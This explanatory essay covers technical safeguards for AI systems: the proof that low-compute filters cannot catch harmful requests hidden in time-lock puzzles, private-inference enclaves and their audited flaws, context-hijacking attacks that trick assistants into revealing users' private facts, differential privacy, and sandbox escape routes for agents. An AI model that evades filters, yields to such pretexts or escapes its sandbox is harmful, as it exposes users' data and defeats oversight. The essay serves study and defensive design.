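*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) argues that filtering the text with a classifier cannot work in general if the filter has much less computing power than the model. The main theorem in the published version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), applies to any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts. For each such source, there exist a model and a source of prompts that make it behave harmfully, such that no filter running significantly faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

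The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is easy to make but takes a set amount of computing to solve, in steps that nobody can run in parallel. In the classic version, the solver starts with a number and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n. Only the puzzle's maker knows the two primes that multiply to give n, and knowing them provides a shortcut.

With the small primes 7 and 11, n is 77, and squaring 3 ten times in this way gives 4. Ten squarings raise 3 to the power 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The maker can get the same answer by dividing 1,024 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, which leaves a remainder of 4, and then computing 3⁴ = 81, which leaves 4 when divided by 77. With much larger primes, the solver's work grows in proportion to t, while the maker's hardly grows.

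In the proof, the attacker locks a harmful request inside such a puzzle and uses the puzzle in place of the random numbers that normally determine the wording of an innocent prompt. The result looks like any other innocent prompt. The model has time to recover and solve the puzzle, but the filter does not. The proof assumes that such puzzles exist and that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Both assumptions are standard in cryptography but unproven.

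A second theorem covers filters on the model's output, even those that run longer than the model. It applies when recognising the harm takes more computation than the filter can do, for instance because the harm appears only once someone acts on the output. Ball and colleagues accept that an output filter is easy to build if harm is easy to recognise.

They also concede in the preprint that the model in their main proof may be contrived, since they construct it to look for hidden puzzles and obey them. They answer that a filter imposed from outside has to work for every model, so one counterexample is enough. This is a good answer for a regulator who cannot inspect a company's model, but a weaker one for a company that built both the model and the filter and can study how that model behaves. Still, the problem has been demonstrated on real systems. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That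 AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) describes a later experiment in which disguised requests got past the safeguards of several commercial chatbots, whose models could decode them.

The theorem also depends on how much less computing time the filter has than the model. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) give the model t steps and the filter t^ε, where ε is a constant between 0 and 1. If ε is ½, the filter gets a million steps when the model takes a trillion. A filter that always gets a tenth of the model's steps would exceed any such limit once t was large enough, so the theorem in this form does not cover it, although a similar puzzle might still defeat it. The theorem also does not cover probes that read the model's internal activity, because it assumes the filter has no access to the model's internals.

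Quanta Magazine goes too far in concluding that there will always be a way through, whatever walls anyone builds. If an assistant has no email tool, a hidden request to send an email fails even if no filter recognises it. The theorem also doesn't apply to a fixed menu of a few short requests, because it needs a wide variety of innocent prompts in which to hide the harmful ones.

Ball and colleagues conclude more broadly that intelligence cannot be separated from judgment, because a weak filter misses things and a filter as powerful as the model would itself need to be aligned. The proof checker in the xv6 project is an exception. It is far simpler than the agents whose work it checked, but it can still reject an invalid step because logicians have defined validity exactly. For harms that nobody can define so well, such as those from advice or persuasion, the argument is a good reason not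 to expect a filter that uses little compute to provide a guarantee.

### What separation costs

The most obvious drawback is that the system becomes less useful, because the paths an engineer closes usually had legitimate uses too. seL4 itself comes without a file system, networking or device drivers, and Heiser admits that building a good system on it takes rare expertise. The usual remedy is to isolate smaller components, so that an untrusted one keeps its functions but can damage little else. On LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, developers can run an unmodified Linux driver in a separate virtual machine, where its faults cannot compromise the rest of the system. Separation can also make components simpler. A LionsOS driver for one network controller has 569 lines, while the Linux driver has 4,775. But isolating smaller components does not help when the useful action is itself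 dangerous.

Fixed rules also handle exceptions badly. A hospital assistant that cannot send records outside the hospital cannot send them to a paramedic in another city, however urgent the case, whereas a model relying on its judgement might rightly send them. In ElBendary's design, changing a rule means rebuilding and redeploying the component that checks it, and work stops if the versions do not match. The same rigidity also stops an attacker who invents an emergency. The hospital can let a person grant narrow, temporary access in real emergencies, but that person can be deceived, so the arrangement works best when exceptions are rare enough for someone to examine each one properly.

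Finally, a boundary gives power to whoever sets it. *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* acknowledges that its design does not stop the holder of the operator's key from signing a malicious policy. The design does keep a signed log of every allowed action, which outsiders can check with the matching public key. The paper also describes a plan to require several people to act together, but this has not yet been built. The log makes abuse easier to detect, which helps only if outsiders have some power to respond. Because it records allowed actions, it would not reveal a policy that wrongly blocked people's actions. Training gives a company much the same power over what its users can do, and outsiders can read a written policy more easily than a model's weights.

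## Should users' data be protected by a provider's promise or kept out of its reach?

When someone asks a chatbot about a rash or a divorce, the text normally reaches the provider's servers in readable form, because the model has to process it to answer. Its privacy then depends on what the provider does. The table ranks five arrangements by how much the provider could still do with the text, from most to least.

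| Arrangement | What the provider could still do |
|---|---|
| Retention policy | Read everything it stores, for as long as it stores it |
| Deletion after use | Copy each request during processing, or quietly stop deleting |
| Confidential computing | Break into the protected hardware, or get users' devices to accept harmful software |
| Computing on encrypted data | See when requests arrive and how large they are |
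| Processing on the user's own device | Nothing, unless it changes the software on the device |

A retention policy and deletion after use are both behavioural commitments, but deletion is still worth having because a thief who breaks in later cannot take conversations the company has actually deleted.

Servers can compute on data they cannot read. Suppose a user wants to add 20 and 22 without revealing either number, using arithmetic that wraps round at 100. She splits 20 into 87, picked at random, and 33, because 87 + 33 = 120, which wraps to 20. She splits 22 into 45 and 77 in the same way. One server receives 87 and 45 and returns 32. Another, run by a different company, receives 33 and 77 and returns 10. She adds the answers and gets 42, although each server saw only random numbers. The two companies could recover her numbers if they pooled what they received. Multiplying two hidden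 numbers requires extra messages between the servers, and a language model would need a vast number of such multiplications. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, a post on Schneier's blog, describes these techniques as expensive and esoteric.

Cryptography Engineering's *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption* (2025) describes the choice designers have usually faced between sending readable data to a server and doing only what the user's device can manage. Confidential computing is an attempt to avoid that choice.

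### How a sincere promise fails

A company can break a privacy policy it sincerely means to keep, and outsiders generally have no way of finding out. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which introduced the company's private cloud service for AI, lists some ordinary ways this can happen. A new version of a service may log more than the old one did. An engineer troubleshooting a load balancer, which distributes incoming requests, may record thousands of them. An administrator rescuing data from a failing server may copy private conversations along with everything else.

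A court can also override the promise. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training models on its articles, and the case depended partly on what ChatGPT had written for its users. OpenAI had promised to erase chats within 30 days of a user deleting them. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had asked it to delete. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. The duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already saved under the order.

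The dispute then moved from keeping conversations to disclosing them. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and in January 2026 Stein upheld that order too. The copyright claims had not yet gone to trial.

The preservation order did not affect business customers whose agreements provided for zero data retention, because OpenAI was not storing their requests and a court cannot recover what a company never recorded. *Meta AI's Incognito Chat* points out that uncertainty about privacy can also harm people before any data is disclosed, since someone who doesn't feel safe asking about a worrying symptom may not ask at all. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has proposed giving conversations with AI a legal protection like that of conversations with a doctor or lawyer. The article is sympathetic to this proposal but argues that the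 case for such a privilege is strongest when technical protection backs it up.

The European Data Protection Board had reached a similar view about governments in its Recommendations 01/2020, written for companies that send personal data outside the EU. It held that contractual and organisational measures alone generally cannot stop a foreign country's public authorities from accessing the data, because a contract between two companies does not bind a government. Encryption can work if the data are only being stored and the sender keeps the keys. But the Board could not envisage an effective technical measure for a cloud provider that needs readable data and whose government has excessive powers of access. An ordinary chatbot falls into this category. Confidential computing might not, depending on whether the provider really cannot reach the readable text.

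The remaining danger is that someone breaks in. Between July and November 2026, HD Moore and his team at the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to AI services. Each prompt contained a fake secret, such as a login key for an empty cloud account, and went to only one provider. If anyone later tried the key, Moore could tell which prompt had leaked (Faisal, 2026, *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*). In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Moore (2026) reported that three providers had been breached and that zero-retention settings had been ignored.

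Many of these providers receive requests through OpenRouter, which forwards them to whichever company runs the chosen model. After Moore's report, OpenRouter removed three providers and withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, each being one provider's entry point for one model. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) adds that OpenRouter will restore the status only to endpoints that pass validation. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the warning that "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside." Zero retention may not protect users even when a provider honours it, because an intruder can copy prompts as they arrive.

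Three is a minimum, because the test detects a leak only when somebody uses the fake secret. It would have missed a thief who read the prompts but didn't use the keys. But the three providers that OpenRouter removed handled at most 0.5% of the text passing through it, according to *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026).

### How Apple's Private Cloud Compute works

Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. It set five requirements for the service:

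1. Stateless computation: a server uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps nothing afterwards, even in logs.
2. Enforceable guarantees: technical limits protect the data, and they do not depend on outside components such as load balancers.
3. No privileged runtime access: Apple's own staff have no way round the protections, even during an outage.
4. Non-targetability: an attacker cannot go after one particular user without attacking the whole system.
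5. Verifiable transparency: researchers can inspect the software and confirm that the servers are running it.

Apple met several of these requirements by leaving features out, much as Kletz recommended for chemical plants. The servers have no general-purpose logging and no remote shell, which administrators normally use to log in and inspect a machine. Only a fixed set of measurements can leave the servers. At every restart, the security chip generates new random encryption keys for the data volume and does not save the old ones, so any data left on it becomes unreadable.

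The user's device must verify that it is connected to such a server and not to an ordinary one with the same name. It does this using attestation, a statement signed by the server's hardware about which software the server is running. The process has four steps.

1. The server's hardware computes a fingerprint of the code it will run. Changing even one character of the code changes the fingerprint.
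2. The hardware signs a statement that links this fingerprint to the server's public key. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the matching private key can decrypt it, and the private key cannot leave the security chip.
3. The user's device checks the server's certificate, which Apple issues only after inspecting the machine, and looks for the fingerprint in a public log of approved software.
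4. If everything matches, the device encrypts the request so that only the approved servers it has selected can read it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

The load balancers between the device and the server pass on the request without being able to read it. A relay run by another company hides the user's internet address.

The public log lets outsiders check what Apple has approved. Nobody can remove an entry undetected, and Apple promises to publish the software behind each entry within 90 days. Researchers can run that software on a Mac and compare its fingerprint with the one in the log. If Apple approved a version that secretly copied requests, the log would keep the evidence. But that version could run for weeks before outsiders received a copy, and Apple also writes the operating system that does the checking on the user's device. The design therefore gives strong protection against an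 intruder or a rogue employee, but mostly just a good chance of detection if Apple itself decided to copy requests.

The same reasoning applies to court orders. A provider ordered to hand over last month's requests would have no record of them. To comply with an order to start recording, it would need new software with a new fingerprint, and users' devices would not send data to that software until the fingerprint appeared in the log.

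Apple also assumes that an attacker will eventually break into a server, so each device encrypts its request for only a few servers. Suppose one of 1,000 servers is compromised, and five servers chosen at random can read each request. The compromised server could decrypt 0.5% of requests. If someone sent 100 requests, the chance that it could decrypt at least one would be 39% (1 − 0.995^100). But the attacker could not target that person in advance, and might not know who sent the request unless its text revealed it.

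### The move to Google Cloud

In June 2026 Apple began to run some of this service in Google's data centres, on Nvidia graphics processors, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* keeps the five requirements but changes what a user has to trust. Apple still approves all the software, but other companies make the chips and own the buildings. Apple could approve harmful software and Google's staff could gain access to the machines, so users have to trust both companies, though each has fewer ways to reach their data.

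Apple added protections to make up for not using its own hardware. It keeps a public ledger of every Google machine in the service, and nobody can alter the ledger undetected. For components that could leak user data, hardware from at least two independent vendors must verify the software. If an attacker has a 1% chance of defeating each vendor's check, the chance of defeating both is 1 in 10,000, provided that the two are independent. They may not be, since someone with physical access to a server could attack both. The service launched without its full set of protections, which Apple planned to phase in over a summer preview.

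By then, independent researchers had examined the original service. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the software on Apple's devices and confirmed that it uses the published protocol. They also found no sign that the model's answers depended on earlier requests, which is consistent with the servers keeping no data from them. Keeping no data prevents the service from revealing one user's secrets to another, but an assistant with access to someone's email still needs discretion about what it repeats.

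Some details did not match Apple's documentation. Each request carries a one-time token, which shows that the device is allowed to use the service but not whose device it is. The researchers could use the same token two to five times. The servers did not check that a token came from the longer-lived credential sent with it, and they skipped a signature check on that credential that appears in Apple's published code. These faults mainly weaken Apple's control over who uses the service. Another fault affects privacy more directly, because an extra value stored with each token makes it possible to work out which requests belong together. Apple reduces this risk by giving all the information needed to link requests only to the server that processes the request. After the researchers reported the problems, Apple clarified its documentation but did not change the protocol or the checks.

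They also found that outsiders cannot rebuild the software from source code and compare the result with what Apple ships. Apple publishes only part of the source, so anyone who wants to know what the rest does has to work it out from the compiled program. Dittmar and colleagues showed that this is possible, but it takes skill and time and could miss a well-hidden fault.

### Private inference elsewhere

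This kind of service, which other companies call private inference, is spreading. On 25 November 2026 Altman announced that OpenAI was testing it with a small group of customers. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI processes their prompts and answers with confidential computing, on hardware running software that customers can verify. The product is in alpha and has no published price, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*OpenAI测试“私密推理”*, 2026).

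Meta uses the same approach to summarise WhatsApp messages and for a private chat feature. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026) describes Meta's design as relying on a trusted execution environment, or enclave, the protected part of a server where confidential computing takes place. Before the summarising service launched, Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to audit it. The firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes 28 issues, eight of them serious.

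Several of the faults would have let an attacker read messages while the attestation still looked valid. The system loaded some settings after the hardware had taken its fingerprint, so an insider at Meta could have used them to run extra code that copied every message. The fingerprint also left out the tables the operating system uses to identify attached devices, so an attacker could have listed a fake device there and given it access to protected memory. And because the attestation carried no timestamp or random number from the user's phone, someone who broke into one enclave and copied its keys could have replayed its attestation indefinitely from a server anywhere.

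Meta fixed 16 of the issues before launch and partly fixed four. It left eight minor ones unfixed and published its reasons. Trail of Bits concluded that enclaves can support private AI features, but only if engineers get hundreds of details right. The firm expects other companies to make the same mistakes.

Smaller providers have already made mistakes. Phala, which sells only private inference, was apparently one of the three companies that OpenRouter removed. Miller, who reviews such systems, says intruders came in through a monitoring dashboard outside the enclave and reached a server that Phala had left in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At NEAR AI, another provider, the vulnerable code was inside the enclave. In early November 2026, an attacker reached a control that needed no password and ran malicious code. Attestation confirms that the running program matches its expected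 fingerprint, but that program can still contain a vulnerability.

Publishing the code does not ensure that anyone will find a flaw in time. Reviewers from teemoon, a company that makes an app for NEAR AI, had noted months earlier that the control lacked a password, but they missed the two further flaws that made the attack possible. In the encrypted service of another provider, Venice, the key for encrypting answers was sent outside the encryption, so anyone who controlled Venice's servers could have substituted their own key and read the answers. Four volunteer reviews, including Miller's, missed this. Miller found no professional audit of the software behind these services, apart from one 2025 audit of a shared component.

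### Whoever owns the building

Physical attacks are a more basic problem, because someone who can open a server may be able to extract secrets from its protected hardware. Researchers have shown this for products from Intel, AMD and Nvidia. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) reports that the makers treat such attacks as out of scope, yet promote the technology for servers in remote places, where physical access is a leading threat. Moore, who later ran the planted-secrets test, complained in the same piece that customers struggle to know what they are buying.

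This problem is harder to solve for private AI, because the company that runs the service often owns the building and can open its own servers. Apple tries to make such attacks expensive and easy to notice. It photographs its server parts at high resolution, seals each machine with a tamper switch, and has an outside observer monitor the checks when machines arrive. These measures help against a few dishonest employees or a supplier. They help less if the company as a whole decides to cheat, because it could do so where the observer wasn't looking.

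Civil liberties groups have objected to using hardware enclaves (TEEs) for private messages. *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (2026), by Portnoy and Klosowski of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, questions whether enclaves solve the problem. End-to-end encryption rests on mathematics, and the messaging company cannot read a message even with full access to its own servers. An AI feature that sends the message to an enclave replaces this with trust in hardware and careful engineering. The article treats AI that runs entirely on the device as less concerning. *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, which summarises an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, is more critical, describing the promises of confidential cloud computing as "built on shaky foundations", especially against an adversary as powerful as Meta. It treats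 local processing as the minimum.

The objection to enclaves is strongest where the alternative is end-to-end encryption with no AI on a server. If one member of a group chat asks for a summary, everyone else's messages go to the enclave too. The objection is weaker for someone who would otherwise use a cloud chatbot, because even a flawed enclave keeps out many people who could read an ordinary server's logs.

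### What users and providers give up

Processing on the device avoids the enclave problem, but a phone cannot run the largest models. On the Apple devices that Dittmar and colleagues studied, proofreading and rewriting ran locally, while summarising a text on request ran in the cloud. The system routed requests without telling the user and had no setting to keep everything local. A user who trusts only the device would have to avoid the features that send data to the cloud.

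Apple's cloud model also lagged behind its rivals, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview leading it by 16.7% to 22.8% on a standard multiple-choice test. That gap was probably due more to Apple's model than to the protected servers. Apple has since built new models with Gemini technology, and OpenAI is testing private inference with its own most powerful models. Limited computing power is a lasting drawback of small devices, but an enclave can in principle hold any model the provider has.

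If nobody at the provider can read conversations, its staff also can't notice a customer using the model to write malware. OpenAI's companion feature runs automated safety checks without showing staff the underlying text. 凤凰网 also describes Anthropic's counterpart, announced in September 2026, in which customers store the data in their own cloud accounts under their own keys. Automated monitoring sends warnings to the customer without review by Anthropic's staff. That would suit a bank worried about one dishonest employee, but it would do little about a customer that was itself the wrongdoer, because the warnings would go to that customer.

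Automated checks miss things, and staff who cannot see the conversations will find it hard to learn what was missed. The company could let the enclave release flagged conversations for human review, but every release would expose private text, and whoever writes the classifier decides what is released. Attestation could let users verify which classifier is running and how much it can send out. If it can send only an account number and a single "yes" or "no", it reveals very little. The company would then have to suspend people based on the classifier's result alone, with no transcript to review on appeal unless the user supplied one.

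## Can a model that holds private information be trusted not to reveal it?

Even if the provider keeps every promise, an assistant that acts for its user has to talk to other people. Suppose a user asks her assistant to book a restaurant table, and the assistant has her health record, which lists a peanut allergy and an antidepressant prescription. The assistant should tell the restaurant about the allergy but not the antidepressant. A doctor's receptionist might need to know about both.

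Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains the difference. It holds that a flow of information is proper if it fits the norms of its setting, so privacy is not the same as secrecy or control. Those norms depend on who sends what to whom, whom the information is about, and the terms on which it is sent, such as a promise not to pass it on. People often disagree about what counts as a violation, as *Say Something Else* (2026) points out, so developers have no undisputed list of right answers to train into a model or write into software.

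An engineer can keep the antidepressant private in two ways. In the behavioural design, the model receives the whole record and an instruction to share only what the booking requires. In the structural design, a separate step selects the relevant fields before the conversation starts, and the model that talks to the restaurant receives only those fields.

### Keeping the record out of the conversation

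*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) compared the two designs using 20 fictional users with 26 facts each and eight tasks, including booking a restaurant table. A third party asked the assistant for one fact at a time, either plainly or with an invented reason for needing it. In one example, the restaurant says that aliens have invaded and will attack the Earth unless the assistant reveals the user's age.

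The researchers call this context hijacking. They argue that it is harder to defend against than a request for a bomb recipe, which a model should always refuse. Sharing a medical fact is appropriate in some settings, so the attacker only has to convince the model that it is in one of them.

AirGapAgent is a structural design in which one model reads the user's request and her data and selects the fields that the task needs. This model receives no messages from the restaurant. A second model talks to the restaurant and has access only to those fields. Even if the restaurant persuades it to reveal everything, the antidepressant stays hidden as long as the first model left it out. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (2026) says of a similar design that data need no protection if they never arrive, and Kletz said much the same of chemicals.

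The results for Google's Gemini Ultra, on the easier part of the test, were:

| Design | Private facts protected, plain question | Private facts protected, under attack | Needed facts shared, plain question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model holds everything | 94.4% | 45.2% | 98.9% |
| AirGapAgent | 97.2% | 96.7% | 88.7% |

With GPT-4, the attack cut protection from 93.8% to 31.4% when the model held everything, and from 97.0% to 86.8% with AirGapAgent.

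The last column shows the drawback of this approach. A selector that withholds the user's allergy could do more harm than one that reveals her antidepressant. AirGapAgent therefore lets the assistant or the restaurant ask the user to release another field, though a restaurant that gives a plausible but false reason might deceive her too.

The structure guarantees that the restaurant cannot influence the selection, but not that the selection is right. On the full test, the selector passed on about 10% of the facts it should have held back. When the researchers described the task only by its general area, such as "health care", the share rose to 43%. They also assumed that the user's own data were trustworthy, but a real mailbox contains messages from strangers, which could include instructions to the selector.

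### Discretion over many tasks

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an assistant that remembers many facts about a user, and draws on them across many tasks, reveals them where it shouldn't. It used ten fictional users, with an average of 147 facts and 46 tasks each, and gave the model all of a user's facts for every task. A fact counted as leaked if the model revealed it in even one task where it did not belong.

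GPT-5 had leaked 0.1% of the facts after one task and 9.6% after 40. Running every task five times raised the figure to 25.1%, which, as with repeated attacks, is lower than the roughly 40% expected if the runs were independent. The same prompt produced different leaks on different runs, so a user who checked one reply would learn little about the next.

Some of the leaks were unrelated to the message's purpose. A message to a landlord about lease terms mentioned that the user's nursing licence had been suspended, and one to a university's financial aid office mentioned a higher dose of blood pressure medicine. More often the models kept to the right subject but included unnecessary details. GPT-5 gave the financial aid office 82% of the necessary financial facts and leaked 14% of the unnecessary ones. Stricter instructions reduced the leaks but also made the model leave out more of what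 the recipient needed. Of the eight models in the main comparison, GPT-4o leaked least, at 15%, but shared only 44% of the necessary facts.

A model labelled what was proper to share, though the researchers counted only cases where it gave the same answer when playing people with three different attitudes to privacy. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that the released data lack many of these labels, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

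These were 2025 models, and newer training methods do better. *It Takes Two* (2026) trained small models to imitate two versions of themselves, one prompted with reasons to share the necessary facts and the other with reasons to withhold the rest. On the same benchmark, this cut one model's leaks after 48 tasks from about 26% to under 5%, which is good evidence that developers can train discretion. But on a different test, where it acted through tools, the model still leaked in 47% of cases, down from 57%. The gain can also be lost, since *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that harmless fine-tuning for helpfulness can make a model worse at telling which memories to keep private.

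Commercial assistants also reveal private information. In June and July 2026, *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika by giving them invented personal details. When Gemini sent emails on a user's behalf, it leaked 31.9% of the tested details to the recipient. All five assistants still revealed some details after the memories were deleted, although deletion ought to be a structural remedy. The list of memories that users could inspect also omitted about 20% of what the assistants had stored.

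### Who chooses the fields?

Later structural designs have mostly refined the selection step. In *Minim* (2026), a program on the user's device scores each item on the screen for how sensitive it is and how much the task needs it. The program then uses fixed thresholds to remove the item, replace it with something vaguer or pass it on to the remote agent. A 2025 design by Abdelnabi and colleagues makes outgoing data more abstract and, according to *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026), forces incoming messages into a task-specific structure. Both designs still rely on a learned model to judge what is necessary.

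*Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) takes the decision about who may receive a document away from the model. A person or institution labels each document with the roles that may receive it, and a short fixed program compares the label with the requester's role and relationship to the patient. The program never reads the request, so no wording can widen access. It enforced the written policy without error on all 2,520 combinations of 24 requesters and 105 invented clinical documents.

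When models wrote the labels, they put 78–86% of documents in the right sensitivity category, but reproduced the full list of permitted roles for only 23–80%. Claude Sonnet 5's labels allowed 64 releases that the policy forbade. GPT-5.4's labels allowed only nine, but blocked 100 legitimate requests. Labelling the same documents five times with identical instructions changed between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 decisions, depending on the model.

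One person labelled the correct answers, so some of the apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements. The instability is harder to attribute to the labelling. Thornton and colleagues argue that no amount of extra intelligence would fix it, because a model can't tell from a document's contents whom the clinic wants to see it. In a separate test on 214 cases drawn from court rulings on US health privacy law, the most accurate model was right 87.8% of the time, yet it permitted 11 of the 20 legally prohibited disclosures.

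People could write the rules, but Bagdasarian and colleagues thought this impractical for a general assistant. The number of decisions involved partly supports their view. Their own test requires 208 (26 facts for each of eight tasks), which one person could review in a day. But a single user in the CIMemories test requires nearly 7,000, and emails and photographs are not divided into fields. Thornton and colleagues suggest that a model could draft the descriptive labels and a person could approve the ones that control access, but they have not tested this.

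For common errands, a short list of approved tasks might be enough. A model would still have to recognise "somewhere nice for Dad's birthday" as a restaurant booking. If it chose the wrong task, the restaurant could receive only what a person had approved for that task. But if that task were a doctor's appointment, the restaurant could receive medical data, so the software should ask the user to confirm any task that releases it.

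### When withholding a field is not enough

A detail that looks harmless can reveal a sensitive one. If the assistant tells the restaurant that the user is coming straight from Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital, it implies that she has cancer. *ToolMinimize* (2026) uses the hospital's name as an example of what ordinary filters for personal data miss.

Facts that are harmless separately can also reveal a secret when combined. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who mentions an appointment date in one conversation and a booking code in another, then comes across a directory that lists the code as a counselling programme. No single conversation reveals that she is in counselling, but together they do. In 288 such cases, a small model with access to every conversation disclosed the full secret 22.9% of the time during a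 task that did not require it. Six memory systems that passed at most five items to the model reduced this to between 5.9% and 13.9%, but a system that judges each item separately will miss some combinations.

The agent may also be able to fetch what the selector withheld. If its browser is logged in to the user's health portal, it can still read a record that was removed from its prompt. *GapLeak* (2026) found that gaps in the information available to web agents were the main cause of disclosure, because the agents could still reach more sensitive sources. Instructions to use only the minimum information helped somewhat, but agents completed fewer tasks. A check just before the agent submitted anything removed most of the unauthorised disclosures without reducing task completion further. Withholding therefore has to cover the agent's tools as well as its prompt.

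Finally, some tasks need the secret. If the assistant only has to deliver it, as with a card number on a booking form, ordinary software can insert the number after the model has written the rest. But if the user wants to know which dishes are safe with her antidepressant, the model needs the drug's name while it reads the menu. The engineer can use one model to choose a dish and pass only that choice to a second model, which talks to the restaurant. If a single model must do both, the user has to rely on it not to reveal the drug, and a refusal to name it may not be enough. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's ordinary replies can carry traces of a secret it refuses to state, and that more capable models leaked more.

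### What a model memorised in training

A selector cannot withhold information that is already in a model's weights. Suppose the user once described her illness on a public forum and a developer included the page in the model's training data. The developer can train the model not to repeat such text, but the information stays in the weights, and a clever prompt or further training may extract it.

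Differential privacy instead limits how much the model can learn from any one record. Let D be the training data and D′ the same data with one record added or removed. M is the training procedure, which involves chance, and S is any set of models that it might produce. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

One record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance δ. If both are zero, the record makes no difference. The limit also applies to anything anyone later does with the model, including prompting or retraining it, as long as they do not reintroduce the record. The training software enforces the limit by capping each record's influence at every step and adding random noise.

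*VaultGemma* (2025) reports that Google used this method throughout the main training of a billion-parameter model, with ε at most 2 and δ at most about one in nine billion. If a model trained without the forum post had a one-in-a-million chance of stating the user's illness in reply to some question, including the post could raise that chance to at most about 7.4 in a million, because e² is about 7.4. But if other pages also mention her illness, the chance without her post may already be high, and differential privacy does not limit that.

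The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. For VaultGemma, a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens (the word fragments a model reads), and repeated copies count as separate records. Some documents could appear up to seven times, although most sources contributed fewer than three copies of each. The general rule multiplies ε by the number of copies, so two copies raise the factor from 7.4 to about 55. Seven copies raise it to 1.2 million, where the bound no longer rules anything out in this example.

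The real risk is probably far smaller than this worst case. Google gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether it continued with the next 50. Google detected no memorised text, whereas every earlier Gemma model without differential privacy had repeated some.

The protection substantially reduced VaultGemma's performance. The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3, a similar-sized model without the protection, and with GPT-2 from 2019. The last row comes from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), which scored the factual accuracy of the models' writing.

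| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions (ARC-Easy) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Factual accuracy on science topics | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |

Privacy may not explain the whole gap, because VaultGemma also used an older training recipe than Gemma 3. Google says VaultGemma is about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier.

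A less demanding option is to apply differential privacy only when fine-tuning a finished model. Google warns that this does not erase anything the model memorised earlier, so it would not protect the forum post. It could suit a hospital that fine-tunes a public model on its patients' notes, because the notes enter training only at the protected stage. The hospital could instead leave the notes out of training and look up each patient's record when needed. It could then correct or delete a record without retraining the model, but it would again have to decide which parts of the record to show the model.

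## What keeps an agent inside its sandbox?

An agent with a command line can search for data that nobody chose to show it, so its limits have to come from the sandbox it runs in. Sandboxes differ mainly in how much they share of the host, the computer they run on. An agent that finds a flaw in a shared part may be able to use it to escape.

### From process limits to a separate machine

The usual options, from weakest to strongest, are these:

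| Sandbox | What it has of its own | What it shares with the host |
|---|---|---|
| Process limits | A list of permitted files and operations | The kernel, the file system and the installed programs |
| Container | Its own view of files, programs and network | The kernel |
| Container with its own kernel layer | A second kernel that handles most requests | The host's kernel, for a narrow set of requests |
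| Virtual machine | A complete kernel and simulated hardware | The physical hardware and the hypervisor, the program that divides it up |
| Separate machine with no network | All its hardware and software | Only the people who carry files in and out |

Suppose a program written by the agent tries to open the file that holds the user's passwords. Under process limits, the host's kernel checks the request against a list and refuses it. In a container, the file does not appear to exist, but the host's kernel still handles this request and hundreds of other kinds, and a flaw in how it handles any of them might let the program out. gVisor, a tool from Google, puts a second kernel between the program and the host's, so an attacker normally has to defeat both. In a virtual machine, a program that takes over the kernel still controls only the virtual machine, and needs a further flaw in the hypervisor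 or the hardware to reach the host.

A separate machine without a network also removes most covert channels, but it is awkward to use. The agent cannot install software or look anything up, and the model has to run on the same machine because the agent cannot contact a provider's servers.

The ranking may not hold if a sandbox is poorly configured. For example, a virtual machine that shares the user's entire home folder protects those files less well than a process-level restriction that blocks access to the folder.

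### Filtering what goes out

Isolation from the host does not limit what an agent sends over the network. A virtual machine with open internet access protects the user's laptop, but the agent can still attack a stranger's website or publish the files it was given.

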